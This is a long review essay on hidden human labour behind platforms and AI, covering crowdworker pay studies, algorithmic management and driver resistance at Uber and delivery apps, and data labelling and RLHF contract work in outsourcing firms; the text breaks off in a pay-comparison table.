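Gray and Suri divide workers into three groups. Experimentalists try a platform and soon leave, like Justin, who gave up on Mechanical Turk within a month and called it exploitative. Regulars come back when they have a few hours to spare. Always-on workers, like Joan, treat the platform as a full-time job. She had moved in with her mother, who was too frail after knee surgery to live alone, and she needed to earn money at home.

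Roughly 20% of workers do 80% of the tasks, so the average member of this core does 16 times as much as the average person outside it. At Amara, a captioning site, 10 to 20% of people did 80 to 90% of the work. Gray and Suri compare this pattern to a book club, in which a few members read every book and others drop in occasionally. The comparison explains how a platform can run without fixed shifts, but it leaves out workers who depend on the income. The platform gets a dependable core of workers without promising them anything, and the unused accounts of people who left still make its workforce look large to customers.

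Money was the most common motive in the 1,729 surveys behind the book, where 46 to 71% of workers, depending on the platform, gave it as their main reason. The others mostly wanted to learn something, use their free time or be their own boss. Workers were more likely to put something besides money first if they had more education, had other sources of income or lived outside the United States. Gray and Suri suggest that people in India who could afford a computer and an internet connection were often fairly secure already.

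Asking workers for their main reason for doing the work can miss much of their motivation. Asra, a mother of two in Hyderabad with an engineering degree, first said that she worked for "money", then explained that she wanted to buy her family gifts and be "part of something" without leaving home. Women and men worked about the same number of hours, but women worked more during weekdays and men more at night and at weekends, presumably because women fitted the tasks around housework and men around outside jobs. In Gray and Suri's view, this lets women earn an income but also lets the old division of housework continue.

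Some workers benefited from being invisible. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi, was paralysed from the waist down in a rickshaw accident and spent at least a year applying for jobs without success. He then found work on UHRS, Microsoft's internal platform, and spent almost 200 hours there in the month before his interview. Requesters reached him through an API, which made it easy to forget that he was a person but also kept them from rejecting him because of his disability. Kumuda, the computer trainer who had lost money to fake outsourcing firms, was by then earning about 25,000 rupees ($350) a month, more than anyone else in her town.

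### Algorithmic cruelty and two alternatives

Gray and Suri use "algorithmic cruelty" to describe what happens when a program processes people's work without anyone thinking about the workers. The harm need not be intentional. Workers in both countries told the researchers they had lost their accounts and final payments with no explanation and no way to appeal.

Other harms came from the shortage of good tasks. On Mechanical Turk, 10% of requesters posted 98 to 99% of all tasks, according to Gray and Suri, and the best ones disappeared within seconds. Workers had to keep refreshing the page, which Gray and Suri call hypervigilance. Suri told GeekWire that this hurt requesters too, because so many people responded to each new task that it was hard to choose the best qualified. He also said that workers had little choice but to accept what the few large requesters offered. Economists call this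 monopsony, a market in which buyers have enough power to hold prices down.

The book offers LeadGenius and Amara as evidence that companies could organise the work differently. LeadGenius, which found sales contacts for businesses, set a minimum wage, gave workers mentors and raised their hourly pay by 8% if they consistently arrived on time for shifts. It promoted some workers to full-time jobs at its head office. Amara let people choose between volunteering and paid work. It broke even for the first time in 2015, and its pool of workers grew from about 200 to more than 3,000, though it paid only about 350 of them in an average month.

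These examples are encouraging, but they involved trade-offs. LeadGenius could offer its workers more security partly because of its 20-hour weekly minimum, which would not have suited everyone. Lalitha, a mother of two in Hyderabad, turned down a promotion there because it would have meant working nights and weekends. Both companies also sold fairly skilled services, and customers might pay more for better work. A requester buying 100,000 four-cent labels has less reason to pay for mentors. Gray accepted in the same interview that better conditions raise costs in the short term, and said that workers' fate should not depend on the good intentions of a few companies.

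### What an hour of work paid

After years of practice, Joan could earn about $40 in a ten-hour day, or $4 an hour. Elsewhere in the book, Gray and Suri say that experienced workers can earn about as much per hour as they would in an ordinary service job. This is hard to reconcile with Joan's earnings, since the federal minimum wage was $7.25.

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, measured pay through a browser extension that workers had installed to see what tasks paid per hour. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the extension recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% averaged more than $7.25.

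The exact median hourly wage depends on what time is counted as work. Adding up the time between accepting and submitting each task gives $1.77, but this counts some minutes more than once, because workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others from taking them. Counting overlapping time only once raises the median to $2.11. Including gaps of up to a minute between tasks lowers it to $1.99.

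All three figures count every worker equally, and half of the workers had no more than about six hours of recorded work, so many may have been experimentalists. Averaging across tasks instead of workers raises mean pay from $3.13 to $5.66 an hour, because a small number of busy workers did many of the better-paid tasks. But experience did not guarantee good pay, and half of the people who averaged more than $7.25 an hour had 12 recorded tasks or fewer. Some had probably just found a few well-paid tasks, so Gray and Suri's description of this group as "skilled, practiced, and lucky" fits only part of it.

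The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but those who paid least posted far more work. For example, if nine requesters each post ten tasks at $12 an hour and a tenth posts 1,000 tasks at $2 an hour, the average requester pays $11 an hour. If all the tasks take the same time, the average task pays only about $2.83 an hour.

Workers also spent much of their time on unpaid activity. Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to use a browser extension for a week that separated paid tasks from other activity on the site. The workers completed 40,903 tasks, spending a median of 67 minutes a day on paid tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activity. Counting the unpaid time lowered the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. A worker who spends a third of their time unpaid loses a third of their hourly pay, but the median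 wage fell by only a quarter because the worker with the median wage did not necessarily have the median amount of unpaid time.

Nearly all workers checked their account pages for earnings, and 92% gave up on tasks they had started. The activity with the highest median time was work on tasks that expired before the worker could submit them. This affected 37% of workers, and those who lost the most time had often accepted more tasks than they could finish. Workers with Amazon's Masters status spent 24 minutes a day on unpaid activity, compared with 43 minutes for the others, but only 21 workers had that status.

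Workers probably spent more unpaid time than Toxtli and colleagues measured, because the study left out breaks, reading instructions and looking for advice on forums. However, the sample was small, and the categories of unpaid work came partly from Suri's own book. The study is therefore better at measuring the kinds of unpaid work that he and Gray described than at testing whether they identified the right kinds.

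A reasonable price per task can still result in low hourly pay. Suppose a task pays 10 cents and takes 45 seconds, so a worker can do 80 an hour and earn $8. If requesters reject 10% of them, the worker earns $7.20. If a third of the worker's total time is unpaid, each hour of tasks requires another half-hour of searching and checking, so the worker earns $7.20 for 90 minutes, or $4.80 an hour.

Unpaid time accounts for most of the reduction in hourly pay here, and a 10% rejection rate is unusually high. At a rejection rate of 2.6%, the average for workers with no ties in the 2015 network study, the same worker would still earn only $5.19 an hour. The requester, who sees a 45-second task, can honestly believe it pays more than the minimum wage.

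### How many people do ghost work

Gray and Suri give 20 million as the best estimate of how many Americans were involved in ghost work. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey reported in Smith's *Gig Work, Online Selling and Home Sharing* (2016). The survey found that 8% of American adults had earned money in the previous year through a website or app that connected them with customers, required them to have a profile and handled the payment. Smith adapted this definition from Gray and Suri's own 2016 paper with Ali and Kulkarni.

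The definition covers Uber drivers, cleaners and people who deliver shopping, all of whom are visible to their customers. Only 5% of adults, or about 12.5 million people, had done tasks online. Even that figure includes freelance programmers whose clients knew them and anyone who had filled in a single paid survey. Gray and Suri acknowledge in their reader's guide that the 20 million did tasks "either offline or on", but in the book's introduction they apply the whole figure to ghost work.

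Two other figures have the same problem, because they also describe everyone in Pew's category. The book says that about a quarter of people doing ghost work called the income essential, and the reader's guide says that 30% had gone unpaid for some work. Smith found that people who relied on the money were more likely to drive or clean, while those who did mainly online tasks more often wanted to pass the time. The book's figure therefore probably overstates how much American online workers depended on their earnings.

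The survey also leaves out everyone outside the United States, including the Indian workers in the book, so the worldwide total could be well above 20 million. Gray and Suri say no other count confirms their figure. They quote estimates of American platform workers that range from 1.25 million to more than 10 million, depending on what the researchers counted.

Gray and Suri use "ghost work" to mean both a kind of job, the human labour behind apparently automatic services, and the bad conditions that any task-based job can fall into. Matt Bodie, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2019, noticed that the term sometimes includes all kinds of platform workers, though he thought it belonged to the unseen people who supply human judgment to AI systems. LeadGenius and Amara don't fit his definition neatly, because their customers were buying research and translation and could easily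 have known that people did the work.

Other writers have broadened the term "ghost work" further. A 2023 essay from the Social Science Research Council applies it to the exploitation of "workers and users around the world" in AI development. The broader meaning is useful for arguing that many kinds of workers have a common interest. Gray told GeekWire that Uber and Lyft drivers were the visible tip of an iceberg of such work. The narrower meaning is better for counting people, and it fits Gray's remark, quoted in Prospect's *Ghost work is taking over the world*, that industries had never before "so completely" sold contract labour as automation.

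### Workers who did not want the attention

Some crowdworkers objected to the way outsiders wrote about them. In *Voices of Workers*, Du and Lease (2022) studied 26 discussions from a Reddit forum for Mechanical Turk workers, in which people responded to interview requests or to articles about their work. The first reply to a request was often a demand for payment. One worker explained that an hour could determine whether they paid the electricity bill on time. Gray's team had paid the people it interviewed in India, but many journalists expected workers to talk for nothing.

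Others said that reporters had misquoted them or had decided on a story of exploitation in advance. One found comparisons with slavery offensive. Another, responding to an article about a "virtual sweatshop", sarcastically praised the phrase "digital underclass". That phrase is uncomfortably close to Gray and Suri's subtitle, *How to Stop Silicon Valley from Building a New Global Underclass*. Workers also feared any publicity, because bad publicity might persuade requesters that using the site was unethical and good publicity would attract more workers to compete for the same tasks.

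The forum's members had little in common beyond using the site. One made about $10 an hour and spent it on bubble tea and Christmas presents. Another was physically unable to go out to work, had no health insurance and wrote, "I turk to survive." Du and Lease argue that no single description can represent both, and that well-meant campaigns can anger the people they are supposed to help.

This is a fair warning to journalists, but workers who dislike the word "exploited" can still earn $3 an hour. Some workers' fear that one article could end their income also suggests how insecure they felt. The discussions overrepresent people with strong feelings about the press. Lease had support from Amazon as an Amazon Scholar, though the paper says that its opinions are the authors' own.

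The objections apply more to the book's subtitle than to its chapters. Gray and Suri write that even workers who badly needed money saw the job as their own choice, and they describe people proud of their skills. Gray and Suri have a harder time answering workers who would rather stay invisible, because much of their programme depends on making the work visible.

### The proposed remedies

Gray and Suri end with proposals for companies and governments:

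| Problem | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Customers do not know that people do the work | Require companies to say so, as a form of truth in advertising |
| Workers lose their record when they change platforms | Let them take their ratings and experience with them |
| Platforms keep workers apart | Provide tools for communicating and working together |
| Standards differ from one platform to another | Adopt a shared code of good work |
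| Benefits depend on having a full-time job | Provide them publicly, or pay everyone a basic income |
| Employment law assumes full-time work | Change the legal definition of employment |
| Workers have nobody to represent them | Let unions or similar bodies find them work and handle disputes |
| Companies pay late or not at all | Penalise them for this and for misclassifying workers |

Suri also suggested more immediate changes in the GeekWire interview, saying that platforms could improve their search tools, show workers each requester's reputation and let workers bargain over pay. Better search would reduce unpaid time, and Turkopticon had already shown that workers would use ratings of requesters.

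Bodie was least satisfied with the legal proposals. In Jotwell, he complained that Gray and Suri say little about their new definition of employment except that it should not centre on full-time work. He also thought they had confused two branches of American law, one governing unions and the other governing minimum wages and overtime. The wage law already covers anyone an employer will "suffer or permit to work", and Bodie suggested that this unusually broad phrase would have been a better starting point.

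Disclosure would be easier to introduce than a new employment law, but its effect would depend on how customers responded. Gray hopes that they will come to care about the people behind AI as they came to care about the factories that made Nike's shoes. But a customer who learns that a person reads their messages may worry more about privacy than about that person's pay. Portable ratings could also spread the damage from an unfair rejection to other platforms, unless workers could correct their record first.

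National reforms would leave out many of the people in the book. An American law on health insurance or basic income would not help Ayesha in Hyderabad, even if she were checking the photograph of a driver in Chicago. Gray said that Microsoft and Google already required the firms supplying their contract staff to provide benefits such as paid leave and healthcare. A company could extend such a requirement to suppliers in other countries, but people who take tasks from an open marketplace have no employer to provide these benefits.

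## How workers interpret and resist the software, 2017 to 2026

Gray and Suri looked mainly to companies and governments for remedies. Other researchers studied what workers were already doing to get better results from the software. These researchers treat an algorithm as part of social life, so its effects depend on what people believe it does, how they act on that belief, and how the company responds.

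Surge pricing shows why reading the code is not enough. Someone reading Uber's code could see how a shortage of drivers raises the fare, but not that forum veterans told newcomers to ignore surges, or that some drivers kept their apps off in the hope of causing one. If drivers do this in one city and not in another, the same program will produce different fares. The code would still be the best evidence on some questions, such as whether the app records a refusal when a request appears for only a fraction of a second.

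The anthropologist Nick Seaver (2018), in *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, recalls Conway's Law, a saying among programmers from the late 1960s that software takes the shape of the organisation that makes it. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, cite the organisational researcher Wanda Orlikowski's 1992 account of a consulting firm that introduced programming tools to standardise its work. Some consultants found the tools too restrictive and worked around them. The consultants helped shape the software, but the firm decided how to modify it, and newer consultants had to work within the modified version.

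### Six means of control

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on software in many kinds of workplace, from warehouses to courts. They sort employers' uses of it into six means of control, with two for each of a manager's traditional jobs:

| Manager's job | Means of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing work | Recommending | Uber urged drivers to go home if three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
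| Directing work | Restricting | Food-delivery apps showed couriers only some of the available shifts and orders |
| Evaluating work | Recording | UPS tracked its delivery drivers |
| Evaluating work | Rating | Hotel managers used TripAdvisor reviews to judge their staff |
| Disciplining workers | Replacing | Platforms automatically removed workers whose ratings fell too low |
| Disciplining workers | Rewarding | A sales company turned its staff's work into a game |

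Employers did all of this before they had such software, but an assembly line set one pace for everyone and a company rulebook was written down. Software can give each worker different instructions, change them within seconds and conceal the reasons. Kellogg and colleagues also argue that workers lose the chance to ask a human manager for an exception. This is generally true of platforms, though people at Uber could still overrule the software, as they did when the driver near Austin used dash-cam footage to recover his pay.

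The review by Kellogg and colleagues is more useful for learning what employers can do than how often they do it. It also presents crowdworkers' checks of Uber drivers' photographs as an established example, although Gray and Suri had written that they never saw this work being done.

Kellogg and colleagues call workers' resistance "algoactivism", a term that covers private tricks, online organising, public criticism and lawsuits. Airbnb hosts who preferred long stays found that declining short-term guests could count against them, so they used a harmless trick, setting filters that kept those guests from asking. Salespeople at a telecommunications company, who lived partly on commission, took a risk by only pretending to follow software that they distrusted because it recommended customers without showing why. The company eventually fired many of them.

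Freelancers who sold their services online concentrated on ratings. Some checked how a client had rated other people before accepting a job, and opened a new account if their bad ratings piled up. Others asked clients to promise a high rating in advance or, after a problem, offered to work for free in return for one. This bargaining made sense for each freelancer, but it inflates ratings across the whole site, so a new freelancer with an honest average looks worse than an established one who negotiated.

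### Competing theories of platforms

Vallas and Schor (2020), in *What Do Platforms Do?*, asked what kind of organisation leaves so much room for these tactics. They grouped earlier theories under four images. Enthusiasts saw platforms as incubators for small entrepreneurs, while critics of algorithmic management saw them as digital cages. A third group thought platforms merely sped up the long decline of secure employment. A fourth compared platforms to chameleons because their effects seemed to depend on each country's laws and institutions.

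Vallas and Schor think each image is partly right. Large platforms can dictate terms to their supposed entrepreneurs, which counts against the enthusiasts. Most platform workers use the money to top up other income, so the work may make their lives more secure.

The evidence on the chameleon theory is mixed. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen found that Uber had markedly different effects in Germany, Sweden and the United States. But Alex Wood, Mark Graham, Vili Lehdonvirta and Isis Hjorth found few significant differences between the working conditions of online workers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The kind of work may explain why the findings differ, since a city can stop a car and fine its driver, but a government has much less control over a freelancer whose client and platform are both abroad.

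Vallas and Schor challenge the image of the software as a cage, citing evidence that workers often evade it. In a 2018 study of drivers for Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, Julie Chen found that 40% used bots, several phones or similar methods to get round its algorithm. That share is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software had made resistance impossible. However, it does not show how much the drivers gained, and a driver who needs several phones to make a living is still subject to the system.

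Vallas and Schor prefer to call platforms "permissive potentates". A platform lets workers choose their hours and methods and leaves customers to judge the results, but it keeps control of prices, job allocation and data. This explains how a courier could ignore company rules with few consequences and still have no say in the delivery fee. The description fits Uber less well, at least in the years when drivers could decline very few requests.

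Their account also explains why workers on the same app can disagree sharply about it. Schor and colleagues found that people who did not depend on a platform for their basic expenses could refuse badly paid jobs. They earned more, had more autonomy and were more satisfied than workers who depended on it. Some of this gap may reflect other advantages, such as education or a better neighbourhood for finding work, but the freedom to refuse a job is still more useful to someone who can pay the rent without it.

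### Small choices behind the wheel

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied this freedom by driving part-time for Uber for three years and interviewing 63 ride-hailing drivers over five years, according to Knowledge at Wharton. At first she accepted the common view that gig work was terrible and exploitative. She told Knowledge at Wharton that she never spoke to an Uber employee during her time as a driver.

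In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*, Cameron says that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred separate times. Some drivers followed the app's suggestions closely, hoping to benefit. Others switched the app on and off, moved to busier areas or declined several rides in a row to push up the price.

Cameron argues that these seemingly opposite ways of working have much the same result. Both make drivers feel skilled and in control, and keep them online, which is one of the company's main aims. She calls each interaction an occasion for producing consent, meaning enthusiastic compliance with rules. She says the drivers' choices are small but "very real".

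The idea comes from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine factory in the 1970s. The machinists made a game of beating their production quotas and called it "making out". The game relieved the boredom and raised their pay, but playing it meant accepting the quotas. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) places this game in his longer history of the workplace. Early factory owners relied on strict discipline and the fear of unemployment. In the more settled workplaces after the Second World War, coercion stayed in the background while managers found more elaborate ways to get workers' cooperation.

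*"Making Out" While Driving* (Cameron, 2022) describes two such games among drivers. In the relational game, drivers offered passengers small gifts and extra services and kept score by their ratings. In the efficiency game, they kept extras to a minimum, tried to earn as much as possible for their time, and kept score with their own records. Both games made the work more engaging, but the efficiency game may serve the company less well, because drivers who track their earnings carefully are the most likely to discover that the job pays too little.

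Workers' consent to platform work can begin before their first trip. In *Selling the self*, Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) argue that platforms attract Americans with stories of self-empowerment and entrepreneurship that few workers live out. Cameron calls the result a "good bad job", one that people find attractive and meaningful despite serious problems in how it is set up.

Her interviews and her own driving are good evidence that many drivers felt this way, but weaker evidence that the feeling kept them driving. Drivers who liked the job for other reasons, such as the money or the company of passengers, might both stay longer and speak more warmly about their choices.

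### Logging off together

Drivers could also coordinate their choices, most directly by logging off at the same time to cause a surge. They gather where they expect many requests and stay offline. In theory, the app then detects a shortage and raises fares, and the drivers log on to earn the higher rate.

Whether drivers can trigger a surge by logging off together depends on how many take part. Suppose 50 drivers are waiting near a stadium, 30 people are about to request rides, and fares rise only when requests exceed available drivers. At least 21 drivers must log off, because if only 20 do, the remaining 30 can still serve everyone. If fares do rise, the drivers who stayed online do best, since each is sure of a passenger and gives up no working time. Each driver therefore has a reason to stay online and let others log off, and if enough drivers do this, there is no surge.

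Going offline together to trigger a surge can still be worth trying. Ten minutes offline costs a driver who makes $18 an hour about $3. If a surge would raise the driver's share of a typical fare from $20 to $30, the attempt breaks even when it succeeds three times in ten. Passengers pay for the gain, including those who cannot easily afford it, so the tactic is harder to defend than refusing badly paid trips.

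*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* follows one full-time driver who started with Uber in 2015. At first he didn't mind that the app hid destinations, because the pay was good enough. After fares fell, he saw on a forum that other drivers were still making money, but they wouldn't explain how in public because they believed the companies were reading. In private groups, he learned that drivers went where they expected a surge, kept their apps off while it built up, and then logged on. Doing this earned him a decent income for a while.

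Then the trick stopped working. Sometimes the surge did not appear, and sometimes he could not sign on. He concluded that Uber had changed the system to prevent it. He looked for another trick but found none worth the effort. He trained for a different job and stopped driving in 2021.

His story shows that the tactic existed and that he believed it paid, but not that the drivers caused the surges. The drivers chose places and times when they already expected high demand, so fares might have risen anyway. Uber might also have changed its pricing for other reasons. To find out, a researcher would need to compare Uber's records of requests, drivers online and fares from nights when drivers logged off with those from similar nights when they didn't. Vallas and Schor also mention Robinson's study of Boston, in which Uber drivers tried to control the supply of their labour, and thereby its price,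 but do not report how much fares rose.

The study that includes this driver drew on about 980,000 posts from a drivers' forum, 22 interviews with 18 drivers, 167 videos and 275 sets of release notes for Uber's app. The researchers used keywords to find about 21,000 posts that mentioned both the software and a form of resistance. Keyword searching was a sensible way to find tactics, but it cannot show how common they were. Some of the posts are unflattering to drivers. One advised them to hide from a passenger until they could claim a cancellation fee.

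*How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* argues that some drivers are better able to resist than others. To resist, they need to understand the software, have other work to turn to, or have a way to make themselves heard. The driver in the example had help from private groups, but when their advice stopped working, he could only leave. Six of the 18 drivers interviewed had already stopped driving for Uber.

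A log-off resembles both a strike and a cartel, in which sellers hold back supply to raise the price. The difference matters because drivers who agree on prices run the same antitrust risk as crowdworkers. A 2021 study by Mareike Möhlmann and colleagues found this ambiguity in how drivers behaved. Drivers felt tensions over how they did the work, what it paid and whether they belonged to the company. Some acted like traders in a market, for example by switching to a competitor, while others acted like members of an organisation and either embraced the system or went on strike.

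Longer log-offs have a similar problem with numbers. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that workers have little or no leverage when there are too many of them for the work available, and suggests that they divide into groups and take shifts. In the stadium example, the 50 drivers might agree that only 25 would work at a time. This would spread the benefit more fairly than a general log-off, but any higher pay would attract new drivers outside the agreement, much as Uber's fare increases did.

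### How companies answer

Dasgupta and colleagues looked at resistance from the company's side. Between July 2023 and April 2024, they held 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers could not see couriers' methods directly, so they tried to work out what caused odd patterns in the data, such as one courier completing far too many orders. Several said they found tricks by chance, and managers noticed some tricks only after couriers across a whole local market had adopted them. This is a problem for collective tactics, which become easier for the company to notice as more couriers use them.

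Couriers learned to hold out for higher fees, a trick much like the log-off, because some platforms' software raised the fee for a rejected order until somebody accepted it. One company responded by capping the fee at £45 and, if couriers were still rejecting the order after 15 minutes, telling the customer that none were available. A manager at another company described the wider contest as "cat and mouse", with couriers finding new methods as soon as the company built machine-learning systems to block the old ones.

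Some of this was fraud rather than resistance to unfair treatment. Some couriers marked meals as delivered without handing them over, until one platform introduced a two-digit code to confirm delivery. Companies also tolerated fraud while it suited them. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 everybody knew about it but nobody cared, because the business was growing.

Strikes seem to have cost the companies little in lost orders. One manager put the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day at about 13,000, presumably pounds, and called it "peanuts", but thought strikes could damage a company's reputation with investors, which might matter much more. This manager is the study's only source for both the loss estimate and the £45 cap.

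Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers unintentionally help to build the systems that control them, since the company learns from each loophole they use what to close. This is convincing for the loopholes in the study, but the managers interviewed could describe only those they had discovered. Couriers may still be using others, so the interviews were bound to make resistance look more futile than it is.

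Resistance may affect more than workers' pay. In a 2025 study of food couriers by Weber and colleagues, those who took the initiative, such as by learning to manipulate the software, became more resilient, while those who only reacted were more likely to become exhausted and withdraw. Causation could run the other way, because exhausted couriers have little energy to learn how to manipulate the software.

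### Autonomy or consent

Drivers' choices in these findings can be interpreted in two ways. The choices may be real autonomy, because they get drivers things they want, such as a better fare, a safer passenger or a free afternoon. Or they may be how a company gets drivers to consent, because the satisfaction of choosing keeps them working on terms they would otherwise reject.

The case that drivers have autonomy is strongest for choosing when to work, a freedom that Uber's records show they used and valued. Cameron's argument is more persuasive about the many small decisions drivers make within a shift, which rarely change what the job pays.

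Both readings predict that drivers feel in control, so asking drivers how they feel will not show which reading is right. Finding out whether their tactics raise their earnings is not enough either, because Burawoy's machinists did earn more by "making out".

An experiment could separate the two. A platform would give a random group of drivers more decisions to make, such as a choice between two similar requests, while keeping their hourly pay and their freedom over hours the same as everyone else's. If these drivers did not stay online longer, that would be evidence against Cameron's explanation. If they did, they might simply enjoy the job more, which would not be a problem. The platform would then show both groups what they earned per hour after costs, and how little the extra decisions had added. If the extra hours then disappeared, the choices had been distracting drivers from a bad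 deal. If drivers kept working the extra hours, it would be hard to deny that they knew what they were choosing.

Uber and Lyft have already changed how many choices drivers make, for their own reasons, by introducing a feature that assigned drivers their next ride before the current one ended. Drivers could pause it, but it started again once they logged back in and accepted a ride, and they reported feeling powerless, according to Kellogg and colleagues. The feature doesn't fit well with the theory that companies keep people at work by offering them choices, because here the companies did so by removing one. It also reduced the time drivers spent waiting, which probably raised their hourly pay. If the companies' records showed that drivers nevertheless worked fewer hours once they had the feature, that would be good evidence that losing the choice mattered to them.

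## AI data work in outsourcing firms and poorer countries, 2018 to 2026

Uber and Mechanical Turk managed people mostly through software. From about 2018, a growing share of the work behind AI went to offices with supervisors, shifts and employment contracts, many of them in poorer countries. This work, which researchers call data work, consists of moderating content and producing, labelling, checking and ranking the material AI systems learn from. The workers are usually employees, but of an outsourcing firm rather than the company whose AI they help build.

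### From open task lists to offices

Self-driving cars were an early reason for the change. A search engine can still work with a few mislabelled images, but a car has to recognise nearly every pedestrian, and workers may have to trace the outline of each person, vehicle and kerb in thousands of street scenes. Carmakers wanted people who had learned long instructions and would still be there the next week, which they could not count on when tasks were open to anyone. Florian Schmidt described in a 2019 study for the Hans Böckler Foundation, a German trade-union body, how specialised platforms had emerged to meet this demand. Venezuelans, whose country's economy had collapsed, made up as much as three quarters of the workforce on some of these platforms.

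Content moderation also shifted data work towards outsourcing firms. Reported posts arrive day and night in dozens of languages and often contain private information. An outsourcing firm can put speakers of the right languages on shifts in one building and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Many of these firms already ran call centres. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, point out that moderators also produce training data, because each decision to remove or keep a post becomes an example for the software that filters later posts.

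Open platforms are still in use. In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who do online tasks there and found that most had used UHRS, the Microsoft system on which Gray and Suri had interviewed workers in India a decade earlier. Clients now choose between their own staff, an outsourcing firm and an open platform, based partly on how much data they have and how secret it is.

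### How people's preferences train a chatbot

Chatbots added another kind of task. A chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Such a model may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, described a remedy, for which they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

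The contractors first wrote answers to prompts, such as a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. They gave the answer they thought a good assistant would give, and the researchers trained the model to imitate it. Next, the model produced between four and nine answers to each new prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking produces a lot of information for the time it takes, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

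The researchers used these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. It treats the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

People should prefer A half the time when the scores are equal, about 73% of the time when A leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as likely as possible.

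In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors' writing, because it might otherwise learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. Nobody ranks answers at this stage, and the reward model can apply the contractors' preferences to far more answers than they could read.

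People preferred the answers of a model trained with this method to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. But the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Where they disagreed, the reward model learned something like an average of their views, mixed with what OpenAI had instructed them to value.

### Training, verifying and imitating

Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville had already sorted such work into three roles in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020), which drew on their research into small online tasks in France. Trainers produce the examples that software learns from, as the contractors did when they wrote answers. Verifiers check software's output, for example by comparing a voice assistant's transcript with the recording. Imitators do the job themselves while the customer believes software is doing it,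 sometimes because the software isn't ready and sometimes because people are cheaper.

The roles overlap. Somebody who ranks a chatbot's answers is verifying them, but developers then use the ranking to train the next version. Work that imitates AI can also help train it. *The Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, an investigation by the Kenyan data worker Michael Geoffrey Asia, is about people who chat with users who think they are talking to a machine. Data Workers' Inquiry, the project that published it, says human emotion in these chats becomes data.

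The distinction still matters because it affects how long the work might last and who has grounds for complaint. An imitator's job may end when the software becomes good enough to do it, while verifiers have work for as long as somebody wants the output checked. Trainers may be badly paid, but imitation also deceives customers who confide in a worker they believe is software.

In *Waiting for Robots*, published in French in 2019 and in English in 2025, Casilli argues more broadly that what people call automation largely replaces secure jobs with small tasks that somebody else does for less pay. This is close to Gray and Suri's paradox, but Casilli also counts the unpaid activity of ordinary users, whose clicks and posts train software too. His account correctly describes where data comes from, but it is less useful for deciding what anyone is owed, because it puts a person who identifies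 traffic lights to log in to a website in the same category as a worker who watches footage of killings for eight hours a day.

### Whose categories the labels follow

Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied the instructions given to data workers at three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina for their paper *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). They examined 210 instruction documents, held 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients, and observed some of the work from inside. They found that the instructions carried the clients' worldview into the data, and that workers who badly needed the money had little choice but to follow them.

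Suppose a client wants photographs of people sorted into two categories, and a labeller thinks some belong in neither. The form has only two options, so the labeller can either skip those photographs, which lowers their output, or choose a category, which the quality check records as an error if it differs from the client's own answer. The finished data then shows near-perfect agreement, which an engineer may take as proof that the categories were natural. On Mechanical Turk, by contrast, majority voting treated disagreement with other workers as error.

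Some of this obedience is necessary. A carmaker needs every labeller to draw the line between road and pavement in the same place, and would be right to reject work that puts it elsewhere. The finding is more troubling for judgments about race, gender or what counts as offensive, where the labeller may know more than the person who wrote the instructions. In one document, Sama asked moderators for strong awareness of local politics and society, but Pidoux and colleagues cite other research which found that outsourcing firms encouraged moderators to keep such knowledge superficial.

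*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, explains this imbalance by following the work up the supply chain. It draws on more than a decade of fieldwork and hundreds of interviews, with people ranging from labellers in Uganda to engineers and investors. One worker, Anita, works in an office in Gulu, checking footage of drivers for signs that they are losing concentration. The book calls AI an "extraction machine" and argues that the client at the top of the chain sets the terms because it can take the contract elsewhere. The outsourcing firm's managers may set Anita's shifts, but the client's demands for faster or cheaper work limit their choices.

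If clients have this power, they can also use it to improve conditions. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that outsourcing firms improve when an outside party, especially a client, insists. Fairwork, a research project that Graham directs, has tried to pressure firms by scoring their treatment of workers out of ten. Sama at first met none of the standards. It scored five in 2023, after supplying more evidence and making 24 policy changes, but dropped to three in the next evaluation.

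### Pay beside local pay

Most of the work in these studies pays little by the standards of the companies that buy it. Whether it pays little by local standards depends on the comparison:

| Workers | Pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook moderators at Sama, Nairobi | 60,000 shillings ($414) a month | Kenyan average of $590 a month |
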